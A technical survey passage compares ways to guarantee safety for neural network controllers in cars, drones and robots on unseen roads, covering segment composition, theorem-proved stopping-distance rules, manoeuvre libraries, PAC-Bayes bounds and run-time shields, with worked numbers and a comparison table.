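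The trajectories shown for this route never touch an unsafe area, so the true success rate is probably much higher than the guaranteed 33%. Still, that is a weak guarantee for three stages, and at about 70% per stage, the guarantee for a ten-stage route would be less than 3%. The method works on a known map without loops, and its program can drop moves that it fails to certify, but a car on an unknown road would need a certificate for every kind of segment.

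### Composing learned controllers under a planner

The method of Žikelić and colleagues requires the equations of motion and the noise distribution. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that requires only a simulator. It also divides the environment into rooms and trains one controller for each exit of each room. A planner then chooses which exit to take from each room.

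The planner needs to know how likely each controller is to reach its exit safely, but the room's transition probabilities are unknown. The training algorithm therefore learns a small Markov model of the room at the same time as the controller. It groups the simulator's states into a finite number of abstract states, and the controller bases its actions on these. Let $L$ be the average difference between the model's predictions for the next abstract state and what the simulator actually does. If $T$ is the average length of a training run and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later success, the controller's values in the model and the simulator differ by at most

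$$\frac{T\,L}{1-\gamma}$$

One can estimate $L$ and $T$ from simulated runs with any chosen confidence, but $L$ must be very small for the bound to be useful. For example, with invented values of 50 steps per run and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the error is $5{,}000\,L$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires $L$ to be at most 0.00002.

The planner multiplies the room values along a route and picks the route with the highest product. It has to track which door the agent came through, because a different door can make a different exit the safest choice. The product is correct because, in the model, the distribution of starting states in a room depends only on the door. Road segments would have this property only if cars leaving one kind of segment always entered the next with the same distribution of states, regardless of how they had driven before. The racing car results for left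 turns suggest that this assumption is risky.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where an agent must reach a distant target while avoiding moving obstacles. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could not learn the whole task, even with extra rewards to guide it. When the planner combined controllers for separate rooms, the agent reached the target with high probability, and the observed values were close to those predicted from the model.

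The planner improves its chances of success by choosing a good route, but a car on an unknown road has to drive whatever segment comes next. To adapt the method, an engineer would have to assume the worst possible next segment instead of letting the planner choose the best next room, and the resulting probability of success could be much lower.

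## Other ways to guarantee safety on roads not seen in advance

Segment composition suits roads made of a few standard shapes with no other traffic. Other methods can also guarantee safety on an unfamiliar road, and some cover situations that the racing car's proof excludes, such as a car ahead that brakes suddenly or a field of scattered obstacles. They differ mainly in what the engineer must know beforehand and in whether the guarantee holds on every road or only on average.

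### Proving a rule for single decisions

The racing car's proof follows the closed loop through a whole segment because there is no known rule for single steering commands that would keep the car off the walls forever. A comparable rule does exist for a car following another along a straight lane, and it resembles the usual advice about stopping distances. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a precise version of this rule and then checks neural networks against it. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

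They introduce the method with a toy car whose position $p$ must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity $v$ directly and chooses again after at most $T$ seconds. A choice is safe if $p + Tv > 0$. With $p$ at 2 m and $T$ at half a second, for example, any velocity above −4 m/s is safe. A car that starts at a positive position and makes only safe choices stays at a positive position forever. To prove a network $\pi$ safe, it is therefore enough to show that

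$$p > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ p + T\,\pi(p) > 0$$

This statement concerns the network alone. The verifier doesn't have to compute reachable sets, and no error builds up over a long drive.

The full model has two cars on one lane. The controlled car has position $x_e$ and speed $v_e$, and the car ahead has position $x_o$ and speed $v_o$. Both have length $L$. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least $b$, while the car ahead can brake or accelerate at any moment and may brake as hard as $B$. The invariant requires the cars to be at least one length apart, both now and after braking to a standstill:

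$$x_e + L \le x_o \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + L \ <\ x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

Braking is always safe from such a state. If the controlled car chooses an acceleration $a$ instead and is still moving after $T$ seconds, the left side of the second inequality must also include the extra distance

$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right)\left(v_e T + \frac{a T^2}{2}\right)$$

Suppose both cars are 5 m long, drive at 20 m/s and can brake at exactly 5 m/s², and the rear car's controller decides once a second. The rear car may keep its speed only if the two front bumpers are more than 25 m apart, and it may accelerate at 5 m/s² only if they are more than 50 m apart.

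The proof in KeYmaera X leaves all these quantities as symbols, so it holds for any braking power, car length and reaction time within the stated limits. The study's eight proofs took about three minutes of computing time in total.

Each network scores three commands (brake, keep speed, accelerate), and the car carries out the highest-scoring one. NCubeV, a network verifier that can handle the squared speeds in the rule, searches for inputs that satisfy the invariant but lead to a forbidden command. If there are none, the controlled car never hits the car ahead on a trip of any length.

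### Two networks that failed the check

The networks controlled a car on a simulated highway that was a shared test problem for the ABZ 2025 conference. Prebet and colleagues trained these networks themselves because the ones supplied with the problem did not match its written specification. The supplied networks' "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake.

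One network was trained in the standard simulator. During the other network's training, cars began an emergency brake with 15% probability at every control step, and 80% of the drives started in states that satisfy the invariant. This second network was also reduced to two layers of 16 neurons. Neither network passed the check.

| | Standard training | Training with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
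| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Simulated crashes, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

A counterexample region is a set of inputs for which the network outputs a forbidden command. The crashes in the table come from simulated drives that the team started from one input in each region. The two checks covered different numbers of cars and assumed different braking limits, so the higher crash counts don't show that training with emergency braking made the network worse.

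The verifier found thousands of starting points from which the network trained with emergency braking crashes, although the network had completed 1,000 test drives behind a braking car without a crash. The researchers attribute much of this to the simulator, which controls the other cars with a model that traffic scientists designed to explain congestion. Drivers in that model rarely brake hard. The researchers also suspect that the simulator starts drives in only a small part of the possible states.

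The simulator's coarse time steps caused some of the crashes. From 181 starting points in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the controlled car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. With finer time steps, full braking avoided these collisions, but the car still crashed in almost all of these cases when the network controlled it.

A network that passed would be safe however the car ahead behaved within its limits, but only on a single straight lane. The rule does not mention bends or walls, and the network receives exact positions and speeds rather than a scan. The check for up to five cars also assumes that each car is faster than the one behind it, which excludes a pile-up. The racing car's theorem covers many road shapes but no traffic.

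### Joining verified manoeuvres while driving

Robotics researchers were joining controllers by matching regions long before they used neural networks to do so. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, compare each controller to a funnel. The wide mouth contains the states from which the controller works, and the narrow end contains the states in which it finishes. If the end of one funnel lies inside the mouth of the next, the robot can safely switch from the first controller to the second. They used this method to combine controllers for a robot arm that bats a ball with a paddle.

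The LQR-trees algorithm, which Tedrake and colleagues presented in 2010, constructs such funnels automatically. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard way to compute a controller that corrects small deviations from a planned path. The algorithm works backwards from the goal, adding paths with their regulators and computing a funnel around each path, until the funnels cover the states from which the robot might start.

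For road vehicles, a funnel corresponds to a manoeuvre such as a left turn or a lane change. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019), from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, considers a library of such manoeuvres. Before the drive, a program computes and stores the reachable set of each manoeuvre for a range of starting states. During the drive, the car measures its state, and the program extracts the part of the stored set that is reachable from that state.

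In the example, a car turns left from a measured state with a speed of 20.2 m/s, a heading of 0.01 radians and a position of 0.1 m in each direction. Extracting the set for this state is much faster than computing a new one. The extracted set is also much smaller than the stored one, so the planner can fit the manoeuvre into a tighter space.

A manoeuvre automaton records which manoeuvres may follow one another. In *A Modular Framework for Motion Planning using Safe-by-Design Motion Primitives* (2019), the floor plan consists of equal boxes, and the vehicle can hold its position, move forward or move backward in each direction. The permitted next manoeuvre depends on the previous one and on the side through which the vehicle leaves the box. The design for a single box can therefore be reused across the whole map. *A Framework for Multi-Vehicle Navigation Using Feedback-Based Motion Primitives*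 (2017) notes that the automaton generally allows several next manoeuvres.

Manoeuvres differ from road segments mainly because the planner can choose which one comes next. It needs only one manoeuvre that starts from the car's current state and avoids the obstacles, whereas the racing car has to be ready for any segment. A library can therefore contain manoeuvres that cannot follow one another, as long as the planner can avoid those combinations.

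The planner must know where the obstacles and road edges are before it commits to a manoeuvre. The guarantee covers any road on which the planner can find a safe sequence of manoeuvres, including road shapes the engineer never considered. If it finds none, the car needs another way to stay safe. Majumdar and colleagues object that methods of this type may require wide gaps between obstacles, which real environments rarely have.

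### What neural controllers add to a library, and what they cost

A conventional manoeuvre controller needs a reference path and measurements of the car's position, heading and speed. A neural controller can learn to drive without a reference path, and it can turn a laser scan directly into a steering command, so the car does not need a separate system to work out where it is.

Verifying the racing car's right turn took thousands of times as much computing with LiDAR and a mode predictor as with the car's true state. An engineer who already has a reliable position estimate could therefore add small neural controllers to a manoeuvre library with a modest amount of computing, though the proof would also have to allow for errors in the estimate.

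Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) built such a library for aerial vehicles in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*. Each trained network flies the vehicle towards one region while avoiding others. The user describes the mission in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A mission might require the vehicle to visit four regions in any order, except that it must stay out of the fourth until it has visited the first.

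The program translates the mission into an automaton whose steps are smaller tasks, in which the vehicle must reach one region and avoid others. It then searches for a sequence of networks that completes the mission, using a reachability tool to check that each network succeeds from every state it might start from. If the search succeeds, the sequence is guaranteed, not just likely, to complete the mission from every starting state in the given set.

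The method assumes linear equations of motion, which are much easier to analyse than the racing car's, and requires the locations of all the regions. Wang and colleagues distinguish between tasks in which the system selects the next step and tasks in which the environment reveals it. Their vehicle selects its next step, so the result belongs in the same category as manoeuvre libraries. A new map would require a new search, although the networks might not need retraining.

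### Bounding the average failure rate on new roads

PAC-Bayes control, the statistical method of Majumdar and colleagues, doesn't require a short list of standard shapes, so it can suit environments that have none, such as forests and cluttered warehouses. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee in learning theory, and "Bayes" refers to the prior preference among controllers that the method starts from.

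The engineer first assigns a probability to each candidate controller, before looking at any example environments. These probabilities form the prior $P_0$. She then simulates the controllers in $N$ environments drawn independently from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and shifts the probabilities towards the controllers that did well, which gives a new set $P$. When the robot enters a new environment, it picks a controller at random according to $P$.

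Let a run cost 1 if the robot crashes and 0 if it does not. Let $C_S(P)$ be the average cost in the $N$ examples and $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ the average over the entire distribution. For a permitted error $\delta$, the following inequality holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples:

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)\ \le\ C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

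The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the prior. It is zero if the engineer leaves the prior unchanged. A larger shift adds a larger penalty, because controllers chosen to fit the examples closely may have done well on them by luck.

If 50 controllers have equal prior probabilities and the engineer then puts all the probability on one, the divergence is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. With a permitted error of 1%, the square root adds 0.24 to the crash rate for 100 examples, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.026 for 10,000. The study uses this inequality to choose the controllers and a tighter version to calculate the final guarantee.

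In the experiment, a simulated ground robot drives at 2.5 m/s for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures distances along 20 rays with a range of 5 m and turns away from whatever is close. The 50 controllers differ in how strongly they react to each ray.

| Example environments | Guaranteed success rate | Success rate in 100,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
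| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

More examples bring the guarantee closer to the true rate, but they barely improve the robot, which still crashes in about one environment out of twelve.

This is possible because the bound applies to the average crash rate across environments. Suppose one environment in twenty contains a dead end where the robot always crashes, and the robot crashes in 4% of the others. Its average crash rate is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.088$, or 8.8%, which is within the 12.1% limit from 1,000 examples even though the robot crashes in every dead end. The theorem does not identify the dangerous environments, and a rare one has little effect on the average.

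Testing all 50 controllers in 1,000 simulated environments takes roughly eight minutes, at about 0.01 seconds per run. Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone with controllers chosen in this way. The guaranteed success rate, based on 1,000 simulated environments, was 88.6%, and 18 of 20 real flights succeeded. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system calculated the distances such a sensor would have measured.

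The examples must represent the roads on which the car will drive. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a meaningful guarantee depends centrally on how the data arise. A thousand stretches of the same racetrack, for example, would not count as a thousand independent environments.

If new environments come from a different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, the study's extended bound still applies as long as $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}'\,\|\,\mathcal{D})$ stays below a known limit. In the test, the new obstacles tended to be larger than those in the examples. With 5,000 examples, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the actual rate was about 91.8%. But engineers rarely know how far the new distribution will differ. If the new roads include a feature that could never occur in the examples, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no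 information.

The more recent *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses network designs that keep the closed loop stable whichever controller the robot draws. Stability prevents deviations from growing out of control, but the paper still bounds only the average cost.

### Overriding unsafe commands during the drive

A network that fails verification can still drive safely if another program checks its commands before the car carries them out. That program can use the proved stopping-distance rule to decide which commands to allow. Prebet and colleagues tested two versions with the network from standard training. A monitor replaces any forbidden command with a fallback, which is braking when the car is behind another. A shield picks the command that the network rates highest among those the rule allows.

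In 1,000 simulated drives starting from states that satisfy the invariant, the car ahead made an emergency stop, and the controlled car could brake only at the minimum rate that the specification guarantees. Without protection, the network crashed the car in 996 drives. With either the monitor or the shield, there were no crashes, and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The two protected cars behaved slightly differently, since the shielded car kept its speed in 6.3% of the time steps and the monitored car never did.

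This is a large improvement for a network that the team did not retrain, and checking one formula takes very little time. The guarantee covers the same straight lane as the rule and depends just as much on the model. The shield acts only when the cars' state satisfies the invariant, which includes limits on their speeds. The simulator occasionally produced speeds outside those limits, so the team loosened that part of the check to keep the shield working.

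A program can compute a shield without a hand-made rule if it has a complete model with a limited number of states. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program calculates the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world, then blocks all actions above a chosen risk, such as 0.01 or 0.001. The shield is also active during training, so the learner never carries out a blocked action. A car with continuous positions and 21 LiDAR readings has far too many states for this calculation.

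Online reachability analysis checks a planned manoeuvre just before the car drives it. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, compute everywhere the car might be during the manoeuvre and everywhere other road users might be. The manoeuvre is safe if these areas never overlap. The method analyses the situation in front of the car, so it does not need a list of road shapes. But the analysis has to finish within a fraction of a second, and the car has to detect everything relevant.

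A program can also estimate the danger from random simulations during the drive. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, do this for a fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera. Networks trained by reinforcement learning propose how to fly, and a planner samples possible flights and adjusts the plan. Another network predicts what the camera will measure further ahead. The guarantee for the next $N_T$ steps has the form

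$$\Pr\Big[\ \Pr\big[\text{the aircraft stays safe for the next } N_T \text{ steps}\big] \ge 1-\beta\ \Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability concerns disturbances during the flight. The outer one accounts for the chance that the planner estimated the inner one from unrepresentative samples. The planner recomputes the guarantee as the aircraft moves, so it reflects the surroundings the camera has measured so far. A long flight needs many guarantees in succession, so the permitted risk adds up, as it does over many segments in the probabilistic methods.

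Run-time protection also needs a safe alternative whenever it rejects a command. A car on a straight lane can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Majumdar and colleagues warn that requiring an emergency manoeuvre that always works can make a robot extremely cautious. With the braking limits from the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. If its only alternative is to stop before a possible obstacle, it may drive at that speed only where the next 40 m is certain to stay clear.

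### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends on the type of danger and the available knowledge. If the main danger is other traffic on a simple road, a proved rule is attractive because it can protect the car even if the network fails its check. A manoeuvre library is more suitable if the car has a map or dependable perception and can choose its own path. For irregular surroundings, a statistical bound may be the only practical guarantee, if an occasional crash is acceptable. Segment composition has its clearest advantage where the road determines what comes next and the network steers directly from a sensor scan.

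Combining the methods can require new proofs. For example, an engineer might add the stopping-distance rule to the racing car so that it could follow another car. But braking would take the car outside the entry region, and the other car would change the laser scan. Every segment would then need a new proof that covers a range of speeds and the changed scans.

| Method | Guarantee | Coverage | What the engineer must know | Computing cost in the examples |
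|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment composition | The car stays clear of the walls and keeps moving forward, for any length of road | Every sequence of the listed segments, without traffic | Exact segment shapes, equations of motion and sensor model | 36,500 hours for four turns, before the drive |
| Proved rule for single decisions | No collision with the car ahead, for any length of trip, if the network passes the check | A straight single lane, with any permitted behaviour of the car ahead | Exact positions and speeds, braking limits, longest reaction time | 3 minutes for the proofs and 1.9 to 3.6 hours per network, neither of which passed |
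| Manoeuvre library | No collision during the chosen manoeuvres | Any road on which the planner finds a safe sequence | Equations of motion, the car's current state, positions of obstacles | Reachable sets before the drive, then a fast extraction for each manoeuvre |
| PAC-Bayes control | Average crash rate below a limit, with 99% confidence in the examples | New environments from the same distribution, for runs of a fixed length | Independent, representative examples and a simulator | About 8 minutes of simulation for 50 controllers and 1,000 environments |
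| Run-time protection with a proved rule | No collision with the car ahead, even if the network is unsafe | The same straight lane as the proved rule | The same facts as for the rule, plus a fallback that always works | 3 minutes for the proofs, then one formula per command |
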